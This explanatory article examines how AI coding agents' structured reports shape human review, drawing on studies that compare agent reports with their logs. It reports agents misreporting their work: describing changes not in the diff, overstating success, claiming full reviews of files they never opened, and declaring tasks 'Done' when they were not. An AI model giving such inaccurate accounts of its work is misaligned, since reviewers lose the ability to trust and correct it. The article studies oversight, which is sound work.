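# How structured reports from AI agents shape what human reviewers check

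## What an agent's report is and what a reviewer can miss

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. When it finishes, it usually writes an agent report, which describes its work to the reviewer, the person who has to accept or reject that work. Much of the research on these reports comes from software development, where agents usually submit their work as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a written description, that must be reviewed before it is merged.

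Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to make its checkout accept discount codes but refuse expired ones. The agent opens a pull request whose description has five fields, each a fixed heading with text under it.

| Field | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|
| Summary | Customers can enter a discount code at checkout. The shop refuses expired codes. |
| Files changed | Checkout, discounts, discount tests |
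| Tests run | All 14 discount tests pass, including the test for expired codes. |
| Assumptions | One code per order. The discount comes off before tax. |
| Known risks | None |

The change contains two mistakes. One is that expired codes still work. The testing tool skipped the test for them, and the agent counted the skipped test as a pass. This is an error inside the report, because a reviewer who checks the report's claim by rerunning the tests or entering an old code will find it.

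The other mistake is in the checkout file. While adding the discount, the agent moved the line that saves the order's total, so the shop now saves the total before it subtracts the discount. Refunds use the saved total, so a customer who pays 80 euros for a 100-euro jacket and returns it receives 100 euros. This is an error outside the report, because no field mentions refunds or the saved total. A reviewer can see the moved line in the diff, the line-by-line display of what changed, but nothing in the description points to it.

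Besides the diff and the report, there is a log, which automatically records every action the agent took. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress that the software around the agent records each action as it happens, while the agent writes the report. The log would therefore show whether the agent skipped the test. It would help less with the refunds, because it records the edit without marking it as a mistake.

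Real reports look much like the invented one. GitHub's Copilot agent ends its work by writing a summary into the pull request, and since November 2025 it can fill in a project's own template, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). But of the five coding agents in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) that conventional review gives the reviewer the diff and the agent's own description, but leaves out what the agent read, tried and abandoned.

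Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identifies "phantom changes", where the description claims work that is not in the diff, and descriptions that understate how much the agent changed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 435 reports against the agents' records and found that 37% held at least one false or unsupported claim.

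The wording of a report determines whether an error makes one of its claims false. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of query. The agent added a guard and a test, and the patch looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so 1 still gets through. If the agent writes "now rejects all other values", the bug makes that claim false, and a reviewer can expose it with one well-chosen input. If the agent writes only "added a guard", the claim is true despite the bug, so checking it won't reveal the problem.

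### Two hypotheses

What can be called the checking hypothesis is that a report with fixed fields helps people find errors. One reason is that it reduces how much they have to read. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) complained about the volume of agent-written code and felt they had to review all of it again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A report gives them a place to start. It also makes the agent's assumptions visible. The agent, not the shop, decided to allow only one code per order. Buried in the code, that decision could go unnoticed until a customer complained, but a reviewer who sees it under a heading can object in seconds. Fixed fields also lead the agent to make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. A reviewer can check "All 14 tests pass" with one command, while "Discounts now work" doesn't suggest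 any particular check.

The anchoring hypothesis starts from the fact that the agent chose what to put in the fields. A conscientious reviewer reruns the tests, thinks about tax, agrees that one code per order is sensible, and feels finished without considering refunds. On this view, "Known risks: None" may do more harm than a missing field, which might have led the reviewer to ask about risks. The agent need not be deceptive, since it cannot list the effect of moving a line as a risk if it did not notice that effect. Estes and colleagues make the related point that reviewers need to know whether the tests prove anything and whether the description matches the code, but an agent-written description is a poor source on both because the agent is describing its own work.

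The two hypotheses are compatible. A report could make people better at finding the expired-code bug and worse at finding the refund bug, and the net effect would then depend on which kind of error is more common. In an invented example, reviewers without a report find half of all errors, while reviewers with one find 80% of the errors that appear in it and 30% of those that don't. If eight errors in ten appear in the report, reviewers who have it find 70% overall. If only two in ten do, they find 40%, which is worse than having no report. An experiment that planted only false claims in the report would measure the improvement to 80%, and one that planted only unmentioned mistakes would measure the drop to 30%.

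One study found hints of both effects in the same participants. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the finished work of a web-browsing agent. Some used a list of the agent's assumptions to find errors. One participant also said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

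Guo and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers. They took 15 correct patches, deleted one necessary branch of code from each, and added a section telling the reviewers what was missing. The share of faulty patches that the weakest model rejected rose from 7% to 100%. An empty section did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from the section's content, at least for these models. However, the researchers knew what was missing because they had deleted it, while an agent that overlooked something would not know to report it.

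### Anchoring, overreliance and forms that arrive filled in

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or suggestion on later judgement, even when that value or suggestion is wrong. Researchers often measure it by asking for an estimate, giving advice, and asking again. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A reviewer who guesses that the tests cover 60% of the code, reads "90%" in the report and settles on 75% has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites an average weight of about 0.54 from earlier work on family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI help.

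This measure only partly fits agent reports, because it needs a judgement made before the advice, and a reviewer who opens the description first never forms one. The anchoring hypothesis, that a report affects where people look as well as what they conclude, is also broader than the claim tested in the classic experiments on numbers. A closer precedent is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people using older, non-AI automation both acted on its wrong advice and overlooked problems it had failed to flag. Those two failures correspond closely to the expired-code bug and the refund bug.

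Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind. A reviewer may distrust the agent and still approve its change late in the workday. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting or redoing work that was fine, which also costs money.

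The format of the questions may matter as much as their subject. With a blank checklist, the reviewer has to go and look to answer a question like "Do refunds still match what the customer paid?" A pre-filled form already has the answers in it, and the reviewer confirms or corrects them. The five-field report is close to a pre-filled form even when the team wrote the headings, because the agent wrote everything under them. "Known risks" would be a good question on a blank checklist, but when the agent has already written "None" under it, the easiest response is to read on.

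People who check a form that an AI has filled in can leave its mistakes uncorrected or change entries that were correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found both errors among participants who checked AI-filled tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative attitude to AI changed more entries, including more correct ones, but they were still more accurate overall because they left fewer mistakes uncorrected.

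### How to tell whether a review went well

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a detection problem, like looking for tumours on a scan. Two rates then matter. The detection rate is the share of real errors that reviewers find, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that they mark as wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, combines the two, so it can rise while the detection rate falls. In the invented figures below, reviewers judge 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty.

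| | Without a report | With a report |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes found, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Correct changes marked as faulty, of 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 10% |
| Accuracy over all 100 | 74% | 82% |

Accuracy improves by eight points even though ten faulty changes get through, up from six. Correct changes outnumber faulty ones four to one, so twelve fewer false alarms outweigh four more misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, total harm rises from 80 units to 108.

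Signal detection theory, the statistical framework that Langer and colleagues use, shows what changed. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault the person wants before rejecting. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, the formulas are:

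- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the table, sensitivity rises only from 1.20 to 1.28, while the criterion rises from 0.08 to 0.64. These reviewers have barely improved at telling good changes from bad and have mostly become more willing to approve.

When an experiment plants only a few errors, a reviewer may find all of them. Their detection rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors found and 1 to the number planted, so a reviewer who finds two out of two scores 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. It also advises estimating sensitivity over several tasks, since one task with two errors provides very little evidence about a person.

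*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in people. In the study, 290 participants decided whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who worked alone. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation, kept about the same standard as those with no AI. Word puzzles are very different from code review, but the result shows that the kind of mistake people make can change even when their overall accuracy doesn't.

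More detailed reports can also make reviewers reject more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, each accompanied by a more or less detailed account of how it had been checked. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, but with longer accounts they rejected more correct recommendations. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The evidence against each planted error was always shown, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers catch errors that a report does not reveal, and human reviewers may well react differently.

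Review time needs its own measurement, because a report that halves it without changing the detection rate is a real benefit that a score for errors alone would not show. A longer review is also not necessarily more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, parts of which were falsely labeled as AI-written. On the more complex code, the label increased the time people spent looking by up to 60%, but the length of their eye movements, which the study uses as a sign of thoroughness, stayed about the same.

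A reviewer's confidence affects what they do next. A reviewer who misses the refund bug may still ask a colleague to look if they feel uneasy, but will merge if they feel certain. It is therefore useful to measure how well reviewers' confidence matches their correctness.

Knowing where reviewers looked also helps. One reviewer may miss the moved line because they never scrolled to it, while another may read it and think it harmless. Only the first miss fits the idea that the report drew attention elsewhere. An eye tracker can distinguish the two cases. A cheaper method is to have software record which files are on each reviewer's screen at any moment, as in the code review experiment *First Come First Served* (2022).

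### The kinds of study available

In an ideal experiment, researchers would plant errors in finished agent work, some inside the report and some outside it, and randomly choose which reviewers receive the report. Estes and colleagues have planned a similar experiment. Their reviewers will see the diff alone, the raw log, or a short summary extracted from the log, and the main measure will be how often they approve incorrect changes. But rules will determine what goes into the summary, whereas an agent chooses what to include in its own report.

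Among finished work, the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest, and few others are like them. Comparisons of reports with logs, such as those by Yang and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, show what could mislead a reviewer, without testing whether anyone is misled. Experiments in which people start from a machine's draft measure human error. For example, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 practitioners did 72 reviews, with or without an automatically generated review, and the researchers recorded bugs found, time and confidence. But that draft was a critique of someone else's code, and an author's account of its own work might well have a different effect.

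Research on checklists and file order is directly relevant to how a page guides a reviewer's attention, but it mostly involves code written by people. Studies of AI explanations, such as the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), test whether people accept a single answer, whereas a reviewer of agent work faces dozens of separate edits, any of which could be wrong. Records of real pull requests show people reviewing agents' code, but nobody assigned the reports at random, so an agent that writes tidy descriptions may simply write better code. Experiments with AI reviewers are the least direct source. They are cheap enough to run thousands of times and help researchers work out what to measure, but they are weak evidence of what a tired person will check.

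## Why a report could help or mislead: a model of limited checking time

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so a report's effect depends partly on how they divide their time. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for something with limited effort, offers a way to roughly estimate this effect. B. O. Koopman developed the theory for the US Navy in the 1940s and extended it in papers such as *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956). The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains how rescue services use it to look for survivors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to people who check AI's work.

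Suppose a piece of work contains an error, and in each minute of looking the reviewer has the same chance of finding it if they haven't found it already. The chance of finding it within t minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 10 minutes, a reviewer finds the error within 10 minutes 63% of the time, within 20 minutes 86% of the time and within 30 minutes 95% of the time. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, so it usually pays to spread the time over several places. In the standard version of the problem, which Iida (1984) uses, the target is in one of several boxes, each with a curve of this shape, and the searcher decides how much effort to put into each. Koopman worked out the best division in 1957. As Lijo summarizes it, the searcher should look only where the target is likely enough to be, and should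 leave every place searched with the same chance of a miss.

### A 20-minute review

A report can change a review in three ways. It lowers κ for the work it covers, because a reviewer who reads "All 14 discount tests pass" knows exactly what to rerun. It leads the reviewer to spend more of the available time on what its fields cover. It may also shorten the whole review, because the work looks finished.

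Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes to check a change that falls into two equal halves. Without a report, they spend 10 minutes on each half, κ is 10 for both, and they find 63% of the errors in each. If the agent supplies a report that covers one half, κ for that half falls to 5. All of these numbers are invented, including the split of the reviewer's time.

| Review | Minutes on covered half / other half | Errors found inside the report | Errors found outside it | The report helps if the share of errors outside it is |
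|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 10 / 10 | 63% | 63% | – |
| Report, same split | 10 / 10 | 86% | 63% | anything below 100% |
| Report, time shifts | 16 / 4 | 96% | 33% | below about 52% |
| Report, time shifts and review shrinks | 8 / 2 | 80% | 18% | below about 27% |

The thresholds come from comparing weighted averages. If a share p of the errors lies outside the report, the reviewer with the 16/4 split finds 96% of the errors inside the report and 33% of those outside it. Overall, this reviewer finds more than 63% of the errors as long as p is below about 52%.

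If the reviewer still spends 10 minutes on each half, the report never hurts, because they search the uncovered half exactly as before. All the harm in this example comes from the reviewer shifting time between the halves or spending less time overall. This is a narrower claim than the anchoring hypothesis, under which a report can also change what people conclude about the lines they read.

If errors are equally likely in both halves, the reviewer should spend about 9 minutes on the half the report covers and 11 on the other, because the covered half is now quick to check and extra time there soon turns up very little. The reviewer would find about 75% of all errors with either this split or an even one, but only 64% with a 16/4 split, which is barely better than having no report. The best split depends heavily on how much agents leave out, and 16/4 would be best only if about 11% of the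 errors lay outside the report.

The 52% threshold also depends on how much harm the errors do. It falls to about 35% if an error outside the report does twice as much harm as one inside it. The refund bug could easily be twice as harmful as an expired code that still works, because the bug loses money on every return, while a reviewer might regard the expired code as a nuisance.

Reading the report also takes time. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) analyzes a related problem, where a searcher can spend effort either on looking or on making the search easier. In the example here, if errors are equally common in both halves and the reviewer splits the remaining time evenly, the reviewer could spend almost 6 of the 20 minutes reading before the report stopped being worth reading. Most reports take much less time to read, so reading time seems to matter little compared with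 how the reviewer divides the rest.

### What the reviewer believes about the agent

The example takes the length of the review as given. Lijo treats it as a choice. In his model a draft contains a defect with probability q. A defect that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs c minutes later on, often at someone else's expense. A worker who wants to keep the expected total as low as possible should skip checking altogether when q is below

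q† = κ / (c − R)

and should otherwise check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. If the agent makes an error in 10% of tasks, the best check takes about 12 minutes. If it errs in 1%, the best check takes less than one.

Whenever checking is worthwhile, defects therefore get through in a share q† of tasks, however good the agent is. A worker with a more reliable agent checks less, by just enough to keep the quality of the finished work the same. Making errors easier to find does improve quality. Halving κ would cut the best checking time for the 10% agent from about 12 minutes to 8 and halve the number of defects that get through, so a shorter review is not necessarily a careless one. But this calculation assumes that every error becomes quicker to find, and a report speeds up the search only for the errors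 it covers.

The worker also has to know q. Suppose they believe the agent errs ten times less often than it does, but its real error rate is high enough that they still check a little. Ten times as many defects then get through. In Lijo's example, this worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once later repairs are counted. If the believed error rate is too low by a factor m, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo proves that overconfidence can't make the work slower or better under any detection curve, although the exact amounts depend on the exponential one.

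An agent's report could easily produce this kind of overconfidence, since "All tests pass" and "Known risks: None" both suggest a low q. Experience might correct the belief. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a person who starts from the error rate they have been told and revises it as they learn whether the AI was right. The theory assumes the person finds out each time, but code reviewers often don't. The refund bug might surface weeks after the merge, and until then the reviewer would count the change as another success for the agent.

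Lijo tested how belief affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions said to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

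When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually as the formula implies. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures, and it switched from one to the other near the break-even point. He then gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%. It checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of them instead of none. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, and all the errors it missed were in lines it never opened.

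In another round, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures passed review in 17.5% of briefs.

As Lijo acknowledges, this test provides no direct evidence about people. He used one model and wrote the costs into its prompt, and the model more or less did the arithmetic that the prompt invited. Few human reviewers know their error rates or costs so precisely. People also form expectations from experience, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that such expectations affect a search differently from those based on instructions.

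### What people do when errors are rare

The most relevant human evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. In the best-known one, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, participants searched displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep finding nothing start to give up sooner. Older studies of vigilance had also found that people detect rare signals less often, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals appeared only briefly. A scan or a diff stays in view until the person moves on.

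Missing a larger share of defects when they are rare can be rational. Lijo's ideal worker misses about 8% of the defects when the agent errs in 10% of tasks and about 85% when it errs in 1%, because long checks are no longer worth the time. This becomes a problem when a miss does serious harm, or when errors only seem rare because the report is reassuring.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Those who couldn't correct answers missed 10% of targets when half the displays had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in 50 did. Those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many participants had apparently seen the target but pressed "absent" out of habit.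 They took under three seconds on average to answer, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this explanation would hold for radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. It seems even less likely to explain misses in a 20-minute code review.

Radiologists do seem to miss rare targets for other reasons. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well mammogram readers detected the same cancers in ordinary clinical work and in a set where cancers were common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary on the site HealthManagement.

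*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

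Boredom may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their thoughts had drifted. Once the analysis included mind wandering, the target's rarity usually did little to help predict who would miss it. The researchers did not conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, partly because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well. If mind wandering is the main cause of misses, a tedious review could be a problem even when the reviewer has a realistic view of the agent.

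Yang and colleagues found false claims in agents' reports, which shows that errors in agents' work are not always rare. But a reviewer may see a *particular* error, such as a refund that uses the wrong total, only once in a career. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied how well people find very rare items, using millions of trials from a phone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

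*How did I miss that?* tested something closer to the difference between an error inside a report and one outside it. Participants searched for certain specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. They also missed more of the category targets when both kinds were equally common. A reviewer with a report similarly has a few specific claims to check and a general duty to notice anything else that is wrong. The experiment had only 12 participants, and it is only an analogy because none of them were given a report.

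The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Adding reviewers can fail too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where individuals already missed more than half of the rare cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a more promising method, in which researchers mixed in known targets and told people afterwards how they had done. This reduced misses, mainly of the kinds of target the researchers had planted. A team could plant known errors in agents' work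 in the same way, though it would have to think of the right kinds.

### Where the model breaks down

The exponential formula implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. *Errors in visual search* found this to be roughly right for clearly visible targets, which people seemed to miss at random, but when targets were hard to see, people tended to miss the same ones repeatedly. The refund bug could belong to either group. The moved line is in plain view, but a reviewer who doesn't know that refunds use the saved total could look at it for hours without seeing the problem. The Coast Guard's guide separates detecting an object from recognizing it as the one the searcher wants, and the formula doesn't account for a reviewer who sees the line but doesn't recognize it as an error. For such a reviewer, going from 10 minutes to 4 makes no difference, so the worked example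 overstates the harm that the report does.

For the same reason, showing reviewers which files they have skipped may not be enough. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested a similar idea with eye tracking. One experiment seemed to show a benefit, but in the others the feedback did not help people find rare targets.

The formula can also underestimate what a reviewer will find. It describes a search that never runs out of places to look, but a reviewer can reach the end of a small change. Lijo's AI reviewer caught every seeded error once it had looked up all nine figures. A developer who reads a short diff in order may do better than the curve suggests, whatever the report covers.

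Lijo's version assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, and that the worker keeps checking for the planned time after finding it. The discount code example has two such defects. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* explains that the presence of one target makes people less likely to detect a second, which radiology researchers call "satisfaction of search". A reviewer who catches the skipped test might send the change back, feel that the review is done, and never check the refunds. By leading them to one bug, the report would then have caused them to miss the other, even with plenty of time left.

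The model also omits false alarms. A reviewer who spends time arguing about a correct line has less time to check everything else, and a report that explains an odd-looking decision could save some of that time.

The two halves of a real change are connected. A good summary may help a reviewer understand code that it never mentions, and a reviewer who tries out an expired code may wonder what happens when the customer returns the jacket. In that case κ also falls for the uncovered half, but it would have to fall from 10 minutes to 4 before the reviewer found as many errors there in the remaining 4 minutes as in 10 minutes without a report.

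## What agents' reports include and leave out, compared with their logs

The worked examples used hypothetical reports that covered half of an agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared real reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 83% of them involve Claude Code. They contain 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The researchers counted each call as one action and treated the agent's last message to the user as its report.

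A language model split the reports into 20,641 separate claims. About 63% described an action ("I edited the checkout file"), 32% an outcome ("all tests pass") and 5% something the agent had not done. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action. If a claim named a file or a command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. If no such rule applied, a language model looked through the log for a match. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

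omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven.

The researchers also gave a language model each report on its own and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as "read" or "write". They scored the list with F1, which rewards both listing the right actions and leaving few out. The average score was 0.20. From this they concluded that a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the log, though they did not test human readers.

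One objection to the omission figures is that a good summary should leave most actions out. An agent may open thirty files before it changes one, and nobody wants to read about all thirty. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports have to be shorter than logs, but the objection is stronger than they allow. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even "I updated all twelve files" counts as a reference to one. Four accurate claims about a 59-action session would still give an omission rate of 93%, and the median in the study was 95%. The same four claims could score at most 0.13 on F1. The omission and F1 results therefore mostly reflect how short the reports are.

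The omission measure also gives every action the same weight. In the discount code example, an agent that didn't mention thirty routine file reads would score far worse than one that didn't mention the moved line. "Files changed: Checkout" would match an action on the checkout file, although it doesn't mention refunds. The measure also does little to identify work that needs correcting, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

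### Reports that follow the plan

The study also tested whether agents report what they did or what they had said they would do. It reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types and compared pairs of them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Vertical bars stand for the number of steps in a sequence.

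- divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.33. If the agent then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests, all of the reported steps are in the plan but only half are in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive repair value means that the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

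Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the logs did. But repair tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this relationship.

Part of the correlation between repair and divergence follows from how they are calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than the log does, and repair can't be positive. As divergence increases, so does the highest possible repair. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that agents describe abandoned plans as finished work.

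### False claims

The language model that matched claims to actions also judged whether the log supported each claim. To check these verdicts, the researchers judged 99 claims by hand without seeing them. The model marked 66 of the claims as supported, and the researchers marked 36. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model marked the claim as supported and the researchers did not.

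The model had rated 35% of all claims as unsupported, but after this result Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how common false claims are. The hand-checked claims can't be used to estimate this either, because the sample deliberately included claims from each of the model's verdict categories. The omission figure still holds, because a lenient matcher could only make reports look more complete than they were.

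Yang and colleagues later checked reports from the same collection by hand and found that 37% had at least one false or unsupported claim. They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request hadn't changed. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the problem.

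This breakdown may underrepresent subtler errors, because users can only challenge what they notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may underrepresent them too, since it draws on 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's behavior. In about 23% of those episodes, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own work. That share grew over time, even as objections became less frequent overall.

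Software may be able to do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught 60% when asked only to look for such claims.

### Which omissions matter to a reviewer

A reviewer would want to know about a failed attempt, a workaround, a risk the agent noticed or a part of the job it skipped, but the session study can't separate these from routine steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer by testing what a reader could learn from a report. They had agents work on 37 bugs in open-source Python projects and report after each of four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. A model wrote questions about facts in the agents' records, and a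 model answered 4,799 of them, scoring 52% with the reports alone, 74% with everything visible in the terminal and 93% with the full record.

Many of these facts could be trivial, so the researchers had two models pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions both models picked, the score was still 55% with the reports, against 91% with the full record. In one case, the agent had realized that, on some sites, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out, but its progress reports did not convey this.

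Two human annotators estimated that 55% to 59% of the missing information concerned things the agent had mentioned in too little detail, and 34% to 42% concerned things it had not mentioned at all. Adding a bare mention to a report did not measurably help.

Fixed fields seemed to help, partly by making agents write more. Xu and colleagues added different kinds of summary to existing reports and tested the reports on questions whose answers a reader could not infer. A free-form summary raised the score from 1.7% to 3.1%, a structured one raised it to 28%, and one aimed at the kinds of fact that earlier reports had lacked raised it to 60%. However, the structured summaries were twice as long as the free-form ones, and the targeted ones were longer still. When the researchers had whole reports rewritten at about their original length, the free-form and targeted versions did equally well, both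 scoring about eight points higher than the originals.

These experiments used models as both question writers and readers, which may favor details that are easy to extract from a log. The questions also cover only what the agent's record contains, so they are unlikely to reveal a mistake that the agent never noticed, such as the refund bug.

In almost any review, it matters if the report omits what the agent did not look at. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

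| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents admitted that their review was incomplete in only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. The reviews with an admission missed the most defects, so the admission was a useful warning. A claim of full coverage was much less useful, because a reader without the log could not tell whether it was true. The researchers designed the five review tasks to bring out this behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

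*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, also found admissions more reliable than claims of success. Nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

For a pull request, researchers can compare the agent's description directly with the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* does this for 23,247 pull requests from five agents, using a score between 0 and 1:

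similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, really changed. The third measures whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand and used them to set a cutoff of 0.61, below which a pull request counts as a mismatch.

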